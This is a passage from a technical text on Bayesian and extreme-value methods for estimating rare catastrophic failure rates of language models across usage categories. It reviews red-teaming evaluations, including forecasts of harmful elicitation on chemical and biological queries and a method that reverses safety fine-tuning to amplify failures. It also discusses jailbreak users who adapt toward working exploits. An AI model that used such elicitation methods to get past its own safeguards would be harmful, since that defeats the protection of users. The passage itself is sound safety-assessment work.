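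$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[p]}{\Pr(p>1/2)}=\frac{\Gamma(a+1)}{(\ln 2)^a}.$$

The ratio is 1.4 for a = 1, 18 for a = 3 and 750 for a = 5. With a = 5, most failures come from queries that fail only about 1% of the time, so counting only the queries that usually fail would miss nearly all of the risk. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where the aggregate risk could be high even though no single query had a high elicitation probability.

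The running example avoids this complication by assuming that a query fails exactly when its score exceeds the catastrophic level. If this assumption is false, the assessor has to integrate over the fitted distribution, using the observed scores for the bulk and the fitted curve for the tail.

### The variance of log q

An estimate this far beyond the data can be wrong by a large factor in either direction, so its uncertainty is easier to describe on a logarithmic scale. For an exponential tail,

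$$\ln\hat q=\ln\frac{r}{n}-\frac{y_c}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Two quantities vary from one test set to another. The number of exceedances has a relative variance of about 1/r, which adds 1/r to the variance of ln q. The estimated scale is the average of r excesses, so its relative variance is also 1/r. A small relative error δ in the scale shifts ln q by Lδ, which adds L²/r. The two errors are independent, so

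$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln q)\approx\frac{1+L^2}{r}.$$

A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. Let λ = 1/σ be the decay rate of the tail and T the sum of the excesses. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/λ, gives λ a Gamma posterior with shape r and rate T. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses the same prior and posterior family for the exponent of a Pareto distribution, which is the same problem because the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential. Under this posterior, $\lambda y_c$ has mean L and variance exactly L²/r.

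Averaging $e^{-\lambda y_c}$ over the posterior also gives a higher expected failure rate, $(1+L/r)^{-r}$, than the rate at the best-fitting scale, $e^{-L}$. The expected rate is higher by a factor of 1.3 in C, 1.7 in B and 2.9 in A.

All of this assumes that the shape is exactly zero. If the testers estimate the shape too, they need the covariance of the two estimates. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives the standard matrix for maximum-likelihood estimates, with the opposite sign convention for the shape. Near ξ = 0, in the convention used here, it reduces to

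$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma)\approx\frac{2\sigma^2}{r},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\xi)\approx\frac1r,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\sigma,\hat\xi)\approx-\frac{\sigma}{r}.$$

At the same point, the slope of ln q is L/σ with respect to the scale and L²/2 with respect to the shape. Combining the slopes with the matrix gives $(2L^2-L^3+L^4/4)/r$ for the fitted curve. Adding 1/r for the count and rearranging,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln q)\approx\frac{1+L^2\left[1+(L/2-1)^2\right]}{r}.$$

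Setting the shape's variance and covariance to zero would not give the exponential formula, because the scale is harder to estimate when the shape must also be estimated. Moins and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the scale σ with ν = σ(1 + ξ), which makes the information matrix diagonal. At ξ = 0, its entries correspond to relative variances of 1/r for the expected count and ν, and a variance of 1/r for the shape. The slope of ln q is then L with respect to ln ν and L(L/2 − 1) with respect to the shape. Adding the squared slopes, each multiplied by its variance, gives the same formula, now split into the exponential result and a separate term for the variance added by not knowing the shape. That term is zero at L = 2, roughly a sevenfold extrapolation, and grows like L⁴/4 when L is large.

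| Category | Estimated q | L | Variance of ln q, exponential tail | Variance of ln q, free shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1\times10^{-8}$ | 15.4 | 2.39 | 110 |
| B | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 10.8 | 1.18 | 24 |
| C | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 6.9 | 0.49 | 3.4 |

If ln q is roughly normal, a variance of 0.49 means that C's rate is uncertain by a factor of 3.9 in each direction at the 95% level. A variance of 3.4 raises that factor to 36.

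For B and A, the free-shape variances are so large that they are unreliable, because their calculation treats ln q as linear in the shape, which is accurate only for small errors. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1. The next table shows the failure rate at several shapes, with ν held at its estimate.

| Shape ξ | q in A | q in B | q in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | $8\times10^{-18}$ | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ |
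| 0 | $1\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.1 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.2 | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | $8.3\times10^{-5}$ | $3.8\times10^{-4}$ |

The effect is lopsided. At a shape of −0.1, the fitted curve for A ends before it reaches the catastrophic level, so the estimated rate is zero. At +0.1, B's rate rises by a factor of 20, whereas the straight-line approximation would predict 118. The approximation overstates how far the rate could rise and understates how far it could fall. Even so, the possible increase is large. Category A contributed 4% of the risk in the example, but with a shape of 0.1 it alone would contribute $2.2\times10^{-6}$ to the aggregate rate, more than ten times the original estimate for all three categories together.

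The variance formulas also assume that the generalized Pareto form holds everywhere above the threshold, so they give a lower variance when the threshold is lower. With an exponential tail in C, the variance is 0.29 when 10% of the scores exceed the threshold (200 exceedances) and 1.45 when 1% do (20 exceedances). But the theorem implies a good fit only at high thresholds, and a lower threshold lets ordinary queries determine the estimated slope of the tail. Analysts usually refit the tail at several thresholds to see whether the estimate is stable, but this tests the fit only within the range of the data.

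The extrapolation can fail at any threshold if a category mixes different kinds of danger. The same problem arises with rivers where some floods come from one mechanism and the largest from another. *Bayesian Approach for Estimating the Distribution of Annual Maximum Floods* (2021) warns that fitting one distribution to such a record can give misleading inferences about its upper tail, and fits a mixture instead. A usage category might similarly contain many clumsy requests and a few from people with a working jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. If none of the 100 highest scores come from the jailbreak requests, those scores provide little information about the tail that matters.

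### Priors on the shape

A prior on the shape can reduce the uncertainty considerably. Suppose the prior for ξ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Because the shape and ν carry separate information, the prior simply adds 1/τ² to the r exceedances that inform the shape:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln q)\approx\frac{1+L^2}{r}+\frac{L^2(L/2-1)^2}{r+1/\tau^2}.$$

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore adds as much information as 100 extra exceedances. In C, it lowers the variance from 3.4 to 1.9. Reducing the prior's standard deviation to 0.05 makes it equivalent to 400 extra exceedances and lowers the variance to about 1.1.

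Weak priors do much less. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025), a study of road safety, uses a uniform prior between −1 and 1, because earlier estimates in that field fell in this range. By the same arithmetic, that prior is worth about three exceedances. It mainly stops the fitting algorithm from wandering off. The Jeffreys prior for the generalized Pareto distribution, in the convention used here, is proportional to

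$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1+\xi)\sqrt{1+2\xi}},\qquad \xi>-\tfrac12 .$$

The prior does not integrate to a finite total, but *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) notes that the posterior is a proper distribution at any sample size. The posterior has no closed form, so the assessor has to sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores it through a long random walk.

Penalized-complexity priors are an intermediate option. In *INLA goes extreme*, Opitz, Huser and colleagues (2018) treat the exponential tail as the reference model and make other shapes less probable the further they are from it, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Their version covers tails at least as heavy as the exponential, and Moins and colleagues extend it to negative shapes. One parameter sets the strength of the penalty. When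 it is 5, 95% of the prior probability for the shape lies between −0.80 and 0.44, and when it is 10, between −0.34 and 0.25.

Moins and colleagues applied these priors to the Garonne river in France, using 182 separate flood events over 99 years. Under the Jeffreys prior, the shape had a posterior mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.077, close to the 0.074 given by the $1/\sqrt r$ rule. They estimated that the river exceeds a flow of 9,266 cubic metres per second once in 1,000 years on average, but the 95% credible interval for that flow was wider than the estimate itself. A penalty of 10 shortened the interval by about 20%. Fixing the shape at zero barely changed the estimate but made the interval much narrower, which shows that most of the uncertainty had come from the shape.

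The Garonne data could not rule out a heavy tail or one with an upper limit, so they do not justify fixing the shape, though doing so is tempting for the same reason. A narrow prior should rest on evidence about similar tails. Hydrologists have a good deal of it, and Moins and colleagues remark that the great majority of datasets have shapes between −1/2 and 1/2, but even that range is far too wide to help in category B. There is much less evidence about the shapes of language-model risk scores, and the shape depends on how the testers define the score, so there is no particular reason to trust a prior tuned to river flows here.

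### Pooling tails across categories

That evidence could come from the other categories. Flood engineers have long used data from neighbouring rivers in this way. *Bayesian spatial clustering of extremal behaviour for hydrological variables* (2019) traces the practice to Britain's Flood Studies Report of 1975, which assumed a common shape for all sites in a region and let the scale vary. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) builds a Bayesian model that also assumes a common shape, with other parameters that depend on explanatory variables.

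If the three categories in the example share one shape, it can be estimated from all 300 exceedances. The variance of the shape estimate then falls from 1/100 to 1/300, but each category's scale must still be estimated from its own 100 exceedances. *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso* (2026) proves a general result of this kind: grouping makes the shape estimate much more accurate but does not change the rate at which the scale estimates improve. It also finds that the grouped shape estimate tends to be too high, because the likelihood drops faster when the shape is too small than when it is too large. For a safety assessment, this bias is at least in the cautious direction.

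A common shape is a strong assumption, though. *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (2017) objects that the most extreme events can then set the tail for a whole region. In a usage log, a few alarming scores in one category would raise the estimated failure rate of every other. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives the tails a hierarchical prior, like the one for weekly and regional mixes. The categories' shapes scatter around a common average,

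$$\xi_k\sim\mathcal N(\xi_0,\tau^2),$$

and the assessor estimates the average and the spread τ along with everything else. As with the mixes, the estimates based on the least data move furthest towards the average. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) reaches the same place from a different direction. It adds a penalty for shapes that depart from a constant value and shows that this is equivalent to a normal prior. Strengthening the penalty takes the model smoothly from separate shapes to a common one.

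The table compares the approaches for B and C, using the approximate formula. The partial-pooling row assumes a spread of 0.1 and an average shape near zero that is already known from many other categories.

| Treatment of the shape | Variance of ln q in B | Variance of ln q in C | 95% factor in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each category | 24 | 3.4 | 36 |
| Partial pooling, spread 0.1 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
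| Common to all three | 8.8 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Fixed at zero | 1.2 | 0.49 | 3.9 |

With only three categories, the data would constrain τ very little, and the result would depend heavily on its prior. With twenty or thirty, the assessor could begin to tell from the data whether the shapes are similar. In the rainfall study, partial pooling reduced the posterior standard deviation of the 10,000-year rainfall level at all the locations compared, in some cases substantially. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool failure probabilities rather than tail shapes in their hierarchical model of language-model reliability. Any pooling also makes the categories' errors dependent on one another, which matters when the assessor adds the categories' contributions.

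### Forecasts of rare behaviour in language models

Jones and colleagues tested tail extrapolation on language models. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model would respond with one specific harmful answer, or a keyword within it. This takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled answers. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

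Their method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. For an exponential tail, the logarithm of the share S of queries above a score ψ is linear in that score,

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0 .$$

The score that one query in N exceeds satisfies $-\ln N=a\,Q(N)+b$, and therefore

$$Q(N)=-\frac{\ln N+b}{a}.$$

The equation in the paper has ln N − b instead of ln N + b, which appears to be a mistake because the equation does not follow from the line above it. We recommend using the version derived here when implementing the method.

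On average, the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal model fitted to all the scores. They fell within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error was below 0.02 when measured as a difference in probability. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model, so its errors were usually on the cautious side.

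The forecasts of behaviour frequency come closer to what an assessor needs for q. With 1,000 test queries, Jones and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.04 for the log-normal model. A model can evidently fit most of the scores well and still be useless in the tail. Averaging the forecasts over many random test sets cut the error of Jones and colleagues' method by about half, to 0.37. The error this removed came from chance in which queries were in the test set, and an assessor, who has only one test set, cannot average it away.

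The exponential formula predicts errors of about this size. With ten exceedances and a hundredfold extrapolation, L is 4.6 and the variance of ln q is 2.2, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.5 orders of magnitude from sampling alone. For a thousandfold extrapolation, the average error is about 0.8 orders of magnitude. A least-squares line through ten points is also a less efficient estimate than the average excess. Larger test sets helped, even though the method always uses ten scores, because the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores lies further out than the tenth-highest of 100, which shortens the extrapolation and so reduces L.

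Jones and colleagues gave no intervals and listed uncertainty estimates as future work. Their least-squares fit cannot provide a posterior as it stands, because each of the ten points on the line is a running count that includes all the higher scores, so the points are not independent. The assessor can use the Gamma posterior instead, by taking the eleventh-highest score as the threshold, adding up the ten excesses over it to get T, and using a Gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate T for the decay rate. If a level is 100 times rarer than the threshold under the best fit, the 95% credible interval runs from 9 times to about 2,600 times rarer. Using more exceedances would narrow the interval but might include scores to which the exponential form does not apply.

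That interval still depends on the assumption that the tail is exponential. Jones and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy to scaling laws and with plots in which many, but not all, of the tails look straight. Their longest tests covered three orders of magnitude, which is about the distance in category C but much less than the distances in A and B. In a related experiment on choosing between attack-writing models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the distance, a kind of error that a sampling interval would not cover.

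### Rare failures on a single prompt

Other recent methods extrapolate along a different axis. Instead of moving from common queries to rare ones, they keep the prompt fixed and make the model itself more likely to fail. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, called ALE, starts from two versions of a model, one before and one after fine-tuning for safety. It compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each next word fragment, then pushes the model's probabilities in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning until failures are common enough to count. If $P_*$ is the failure rate at the amplified setting $\alpha_*$ and s is the slope of its logarithm there, the estimate at the original setting β is

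$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\hat s}.$$

The token probabilities of the sampled failures give the slope, so one batch of 1,024 labelled runs is enough for both quantities. In 37 of 41 test cases built on the open model Qwen3-8B, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The lowest of those counts were a few failures per 100,000 runs.

Reichherzer and colleagues bound the error in the log rate by three terms: the error in the measured rate, the error in the slope times the distance, and half the maximum curvature times the distance squared. The curvature affects this error as the shape parameter affects the error in a fitted generalized Pareto tail, and it is just as hard to estimate from one end of the curve. The bands in their plots widen with distance but omit the curvature term and any error from the choice of where to measure.

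Their benchmark results show how much that omission can matter. For 12 cases in which the model wrote whole functions, they report the ratio of ALE's estimate to the direct count, with a 95% interval for sampling error in both. Only seven of the 12 intervals contain one. In the two worst cases, the estimate was about one-eighth of the direct count and about five times the direct count, respectively.

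Importance sampling, which reweights the amplified failures by how probable they would be in the original model, does not need a straight line. It can still miss failures that rarely appear under amplification. In one case, the amplified batch did not contain the kinds of failure the original model produced. The reweighted estimate was about 1% of the direct count, and its 95% interval reached only 2%. A selection rule adapted from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did no better in that case. Reichherzer and colleagues also compared ALE with a 2026 method by Pernice and Aranguri that fits a line to several amplified settings. With the same number of labels, the 2026 method was typically off by a factor of 2.1, and ALE by a factor of 1.35.

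None of these single-prompt methods can estimate a category's failure rate alone, because a category contains many prompts. But an assessor could use them to estimate the elicitation probabilities of individual queries, then fit the tail to those probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling takes a lot of compute for these estimates and suggested importance sampling to reduce it. Errors in the individual probabilities would add to the uncertainty about the tail, and a bias shared by all the prompts would shift the whole curve, no matter how many queries the testers scored.

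## Combining the two posteriors by simulation

Simulation combines the two posteriors by drawing possible values for every unknown, calculating the aggregate rate they imply, and repeating this many times. For labelled categories with exponential tails, each posterior draw takes four steps.

1. Draw a complete mix w from the Dirichlet posterior. One way is to draw a Gamma variable with shape $\alpha_k+m_k$ for each category and divide each by their total.
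2. For each category, draw the share $\zeta_k$ of queries above the threshold from a Beta distribution with parameters $r_k+1/2$ and $n_k-r_k+1/2$, where $n_k$ is the number of test queries. Then draw the tail's decay rate $\lambda_k$ from its Gamma posterior.
3. Compute each category failure rate, $q_k=\zeta_k e^{-\lambda_k y_k}$, where $y_k$ is the distance from the threshold to the catastrophic level.
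4. Form the weighted sum $R=\sum_k w_k q_k$ and store it.

If the tail's shape is also unknown, step 2 draws the scale and shape as a pair, and step 3 uses the generalized Pareto formula. A draw whose tail ends below the catastrophic level gives a failure rate of zero.

One draw in the running example might have shares of 90.10%, 9.66% and 0.24% and failure rates of $4\times10^{-9}$, $2.1\times10^{-6}$ and $3.5\times10^{-5}$, for an R of $2.9\times10^{-7}$. After 100,000 draws, the assessor sorts the stored values of R. The 97,500th value is the 97.5% quantile, and the range from the 2,500th to the 97,500th is a 95% credible interval. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and Zhou, 2017) describes the same procedure for any system whose inputs come from limited data, such as a call centre or a power grid.

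With a flat prior on the mix and exponential tails, the running example has this posterior for R:

| Summary of R | Value |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the best-fitting values | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Median | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| Mean | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| 95% quantile | $7.8\times10^{-7}$ |
| 95% credible interval | $0.78\times10^{-7}$ to $9.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| 99% quantile | $12.5\times10^{-7}$ |

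R has about a 65% chance of being higher than the estimate from the best-fitting values. Each category's rate is about as likely to be above its best-fitting value as below it, but the possible increases are much larger than the possible decreases. One high rate is enough to raise R, so R is low only if the rates for B and C are both low.

Step 3 is harder when the chance of failure varies between queries and $q_k$ is an average elicitation probability with no simple formula. Estimating that average from a few simulated queries adds noise to every value of R, which widens the interval. Zhu and colleagues analyse this nested simulation and show that the noise shrinks as more queries are simulated for each average. Numerical integration, where feasible, avoids the noise.

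### How many draws are enough

More draws make the computed quantiles more accurate, but they add no information about R. The number needed depends on how thinly the draws are spread around the quantile. Sewell and Arakkal (2026), in *bayesics*, give a formula for independent draws. Applied to the logarithm of R, it says that the p-quantile will be within a relative error ε of its true value, with 95% probability, after about

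$$J=p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{\varepsilon\,g}\right)^2$$

draws, where g is the posterior density of ln R at that quantile. In the running example this gives roughly the following numbers, with the corresponding figures for the mean.

| Summary | Draws for ±5% | Draws for ±1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 900 | 22,000 |
| 97.5% quantile | 5,500 | 140,000 |
| 99% quantile | 14,000 | 350,000 |

The error that software reports for the mean is therefore a poor guide to the error in an upper limit. In a simple regression, Sewell and Arakkal found that the end of a 95% interval had a simulation error of 0.0133, while the reported error for the mean was between 0.0034 and 0.0047.

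The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes international guidance on measurement uncertainty, suggests similar numbers: at least 10,000/(1 − p) draws for an interval with coverage p (JCGM, 2008). That is 200,000 draws for a 95% interval and a million for a 99% one. A million draws of a simple model take a few seconds. The guide also describes an adaptive method, which runs batches of at least 10,000 draws until the results agree to within a chosen tolerance.

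A few thousand draws can be too few even for a simple combination. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) combines the posteriors of two groups of patients with fixed weights of 50% each, and neither 1,000 nor 2,000 draws met its preset stability criteria. It uses 5,000 instead, but 5,000 was also the reference for the comparison, so the test could not show that 5,000 was enough.

Markov chain Monte Carlo needs even more draws, because each draw resembles the one before it. If 100,000 correlated draws carry as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the formula should use 10,000. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) notes that analysts almost always report such quantiles without reporting the simulation error. For extreme quantiles of thick-tailed distributions, the error estimate can be unreliable too, since few draws land that far out. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*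 (2019) suggests fitting an extreme-value model to the largest draws, but this would mean extrapolating a tail for the second time in the same analysis. Running more draws is safer when they take little compute.

### Why each draw must stay together

In each draw, the assessor has to sample all the shares together from the Dirichlet. If every category had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, for example, R would be 1 in 1,000 whatever the mix. But shares sampled separately would sum to slightly more or less than one, so R would appear uncertain when it is not.

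The scale and shape of each tail also need to be drawn jointly. Their estimates are negatively correlated, because a larger scale with a smaller shape can fit the same exceedances about equally well. With a free shape in category C, drawing the two separately would raise the approximate variance of ln q from 3.4 to 6.7, because it would pair large scales with large shapes, which is improbable given the test scores.

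A common shortcut is to multiply the endpoints of the separate intervals instead of using the draws. In the running example, multiplying the upper 97.5% limits of each category's share and failure rate and adding the products gives $15\times10^{-7}$. Doing the same with the lower limits gives $0.26\times10^{-7}$. This range is far wider than the correct 95% interval and contains more than 99% of the posterior probability.

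The shortcut fails because the unknowns are unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once. If two independent unknowns each have a 2.5% chance of exceeding their upper limits, the chance that both do is about 1 in 1,600. The upper limits for the three shares also sum to 101.3%, so no possible mix has all three shares at their limits. The shortcut errs on the cautious side here, but the size of its error depends on the number of categories and how the risk is spread among them, so its result has no stated probability.

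### A worked example with five categories

Pietrantuono and colleagues combine a Dirichlet posterior for the mix with a Beta posterior for each failure rate. In their hypothetical web service, the first 4,000 requests supply both the counts for the mix and the failures, and each failure rate has a flat prior.

| Category | Requests | Failures | Expected share | Expected failure rate | Contribution to mean R |
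|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 7.5% | 3/302 | 0.000745 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 20% | 2/802 | 0.000499 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 37.5% | 2/1,502 | 0.000499 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 25% | 2/1,002 | 0.000499 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 10% | 1/402 | 0.000249 |

The contributions sum to 0.002491, the posterior mean that they report. It needs no simulation. When the shares and the failure rates are independent, the mean of each product is the product of the means:

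$$\mathrm{E}[R]=\sum_k \mathrm{E}[w_k]\,\mathrm{E}[q_k].$$

Computing the whole posterior distribution of R generally requires an integral or a simulation, but there is a shortcut here because each category's expected share is proportional to its number of requests. The posterior is then close to a Gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 4,000, which gives a 95% credible interval of about 0.0012 to 0.0043. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the failure rates.

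Five of the 4,000 requests failed, a proportion of 0.00125, so the posterior mean is twice the observed rate. Each of the five flat priors adds the equivalent of one failure, so together they add as many failures as were observed. If the same requests fell evenly into 100 categories, each with its own flat prior, the expected failure rate would be 2.5%, twenty times the observed rate. The same problem arose with unseen categories in the mix. An assessor who divides a system more finely needs to set the priors so that the overall value they imply for R stays sensible.

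The model is easy to update with new data. After 100 more requests without a failure, spread across the categories in roughly the usual proportions, the expected rate falls from 0.002491 to 0.002430. If a batch of 100 instead includes four failures, the rate rises to 0.003404. The old data outweigh the new in both cases, which is reasonable if the service has not changed.

### When the two posteriors can be drawn separately

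The algorithm draws the mix without looking at the failure rates. This is correct if the joint posterior factorises, meaning that it splits into one part for the mix and one for the rates:

$$p(w,q\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\Big[p(w)\prod_k w_k^{m_k}\Big]\times\Big[p(q)\,p(\text{tests}\mid q)\Big].$$

Separate datasets make this plausible, but they are not essential. In the web-service example the same requests inform both parts. If $x_k$ of the $m_k$ requests in category k fail, the likelihood is

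$$\prod_k w_k^{m_k}\times\prod_k q_k^{x_k}(1-q_k)^{m_k-x_k},$$

which still splits. It stops splitting if the outcome affects what enters the log. An operator might keep every failed request but only 1% of the others, so that a category with many failures looks more common than it is. The same thing happens if a classifier reads the model's answer and assigns a query to the hazardous category because the answer was harmful.

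The priors must also be independent, so learning the failure rates must not change the assessor's view of the mix. Even when that holds, the failure rates may depend on one another. Pietrantuono and colleagues treat them as independent, arguing that an assessor may see good or bad results in one category without changing their mind about the others. They acknowledge this as a limitation and note that overlapping categories make it worse. The assumption looks doubtful for a language model, because most assessors who saw a jailbreak work on requests in category B would at least suspect that it works in C.

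Pooling builds this dependence into the model. When B and C share one tail shape, estimated from the exceedances in all three categories, the logarithms of their failure rates have a correlation of about 0.76 under the earlier variance approximation. Step 2 then has to draw the common shape once and use it in every category. With partial pooling, it first draws the average shape and the spread of shapes, then draws a shape for each category given those two values.

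Correlation between the failure rates does not change the mean of R, since the mean of a sum does not depend on correlation. Positive correlation widens the interval, because a high rate in one category is less often offset by a low rate in another. In the example with exponential tails, if the three contributions always rose and fell together, the 95% interval would run from $0.34\times10^{-7}$ to $13\times10^{-7}$, instead of $0.78\times10^{-7}$ to $9.6\times10^{-7}$. Pooling can still narrow the final interval if it reduces each category's uncertainty enough to outweigh the effect of the correlation.

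Pietrantuono and colleagues suggest using a copula for dependence that does not come from a shared parameter. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen dependence. They know of no reliable way to estimate the strength of that dependence by observing the software in operation. An assessor can still run the simulation with no dependence and with strong dependence, and see how much the upper limit changes.

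### When the mix and the failure rates move together

Even a correct posterior for past data can mislead if the category failure rates change with the mix. Suppose category C's share doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% because a new group of users arrives, and their queries fail ten times as often as those of existing users. C's failure rate rises from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $2.75\times10^{-4}$, so its contribution to R rises elevenfold, whereas a model that updates only the share would show it doubling.

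The assessor can look for this by scoring logged queries in the same way as the test queries. If both samples come from the same population, about 5% of the logged queries in C should exceed the threshold. With only 20 such queries, the expected number is one, so finding two or three would be weak evidence of a change. With 2,000, the expected number is 100, which is enough to detect a moderate change, although the comparison would still provide little information about scores beyond the observed range. If the change is real, splitting C by type of user is better than adjusting a single average rate.

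Attackers create a more direct link, because they move towards whatever works. The model of Pietrantuono and colleagues was built for web services and has no term for users who look for failures. Once $w_k$ and $q_k$ covary, the mean contribution of a category is

$$\mathrm{E}[w_k q_k]=\mathrm{E}[w_k]\,\mathrm{E}[q_k]+\mathrm{Cov}(w_k,q_k),$$

so a positive covariance raises the mean as well as the spread. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C's share grows with the square root of its failure rate. If ln q is roughly normal with a variance of 0.49, the covariance makes C's mean contribution 28% higher than the product of the two means. The upper 95% limit on the contribution moves from 3.9 times its median to 7.8 times.

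The simulation can represent this response by reversing the first two steps, drawing the failure rates first and then a mix whose hazardous shares depend on them. The strength of the response is hard to choose because a log from before attackers discovered a weakness doesn't show how many will use it afterwards. It has to be estimated from experience with other systems or by judgement. Independent draws leave out the response, so the resulting interval for R applies only if users behave as they did when the log was collected.

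### Categories inferred from the same data

So far every query has had a category label, even if a classifier sometimes assigned the wrong one. Without labels, the assessor has to infer the shares and the tails together from a single set of scores, and the posterior no longer factorises. A high score might come from a common group with a heavy tail or from a rare group with a high average, and the two explanations imply different shares as well as different tails.

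Flood records pose this problem when two kinds of weather cause floods and the record contains only the largest flood of each year. The two-component extreme value model assumes that process i produces an average of $\mu_i$ floods a year, with exponential sizes of mean $\theta_i$. The probability that a year's largest flood is at most x is then

$$\exp\left(-\mu_1e^{-x/\theta_1}-\mu_2e^{-x/\theta_2}\right).$$

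Swapping the two processes leaves the formula unchanged, so an unconstrained posterior contains every solution twice, with the process labels swapped. Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis, in *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation* (2024), prevent this by requiring $\theta_1<\theta_2$, so that process 2 governs the largest floods.

A harder problem is degeneracy, where the data cannot identify one of the processes. This can happen because one process produces almost none of the recorded floods or because the two are nearly identical. Totaro and colleagues could identify both processes in an artificial record of 100 years. When they kept only the first 25 years, in which process 1 would produce about eight floods on average, the posterior for its mean size had two peaks. An assessor who summarised such a posterior by its mean and standard deviation could describe values between the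 peaks that fit the data poorly.

Across 31 Australian catchments, the data always identified process 2 well, and the model's intervals for rare floods were about half as wide as those of a standard alternative. The intervals are narrower partly because the model assumes that large floods have an exponential tail, which narrows an interval whether or not it is true, so their width alone doesn't justify inferring the components. At five sites, four or more floods fell outside the model's 95% limits, and at one of these sites the three largest floods were all well above the upper limit.

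Process 2 was also easy to identify because it usually produced more than half of the recorded floods. In the running example, the dangerous category accounts for only 0.2% of queries, so without labels it could barely be identified from the data.

More flexible mixture models have the same weakness. In *Bayesian Mixture Models for Heterogeneous Extremes*, Carcaiso, de Carvalho and colleagues (2025) infer the number of components, their weights and their tails from unlabelled maxima. When they fitted the model to 619 seasonal rainfall maxima from Lisbon, 99.6% of its draws had two components. One consisted mostly of summer maxima, even though the data didn't include the seasons. But in a simulation where the smallest of three components supplied 15% of 1,000 observations, the model had noticeable difficulty separating the smaller components, and a 0.2% component would supply only two observations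 in a sample of that size.

In that simulation, Carcaiso and colleagues still recovered the overall upper quantiles fairly well. Errors in a component's weight can offset errors in its tail, so the total may be better known than its parts. Computing R preserves this offset only if the weights and tail parameters in each calculation come from the same posterior draw.

Even imperfect labels are worth keeping. An unlabelled mixture is more useful within a category, for example to allow for an unknown group of jailbreak users in C.

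### What to report

The median is the best single description of where R probably lies. Multiplying the mean by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. In the running example, that is 3.3 failures in ten million queries, whereas using the median would give 2.7. Both should be reported, because a large gap between them is a sign that a few extreme draws dominate the mean.

When the tail shape is free, the mean failure rate can be far above the median. Suppose the shape in category A is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and the other tail parameter, ν, is held at its estimate. The median failure rate is $1\times10^{-8}$, but the mean is about $2.1\times10^{-6}$, more than 200 times higher. About 70% of that mean comes from the 7% of draws in which the shape exceeds 0.15. JCGM warns that the mean may not exist for some heavy-tailed inputs, although an interval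 still does. A failure rate cannot exceed one, so its mean always exists, but that mean can depend almost entirely on the weight the prior places on shapes that the data have not ruled out.

An upper quantile suits a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The assessor should choose the level before running the simulation and state whether the limit is one-sided. In the example, R has a 5% chance of exceeding $7.8\times10^{-7}$ and a 2.5% chance of exceeding $9.6\times10^{-7}$, so without an explanation readers could take "the 95% limit" to mean either number.

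The chance of no failures in the next N queries is often easier to understand than a rate. For a known R and independent queries it is $(1-R)^N$, and for an uncertain R it is the average over the posterior:

$$\Pr(\text{no failures in }N)=\mathrm{E}\big[(1-R)^N\big]\approx\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-R_j)^N .$$

Pietrantuono and colleagues give the same quantity as an integral. Putting the mean of R into $(1-R)^N$ always gives too low an answer when R is uncertain and N is greater than one, because the curve bends upwards, so low values of R raise the average by more than high values reduce it. Using the best-fitting estimate of R instead can give an answer that is too low or too high.

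| Queries | Full posterior | Mean of R plugged in | Best-fitting estimate plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| 10 million | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| 50 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 31,000 |

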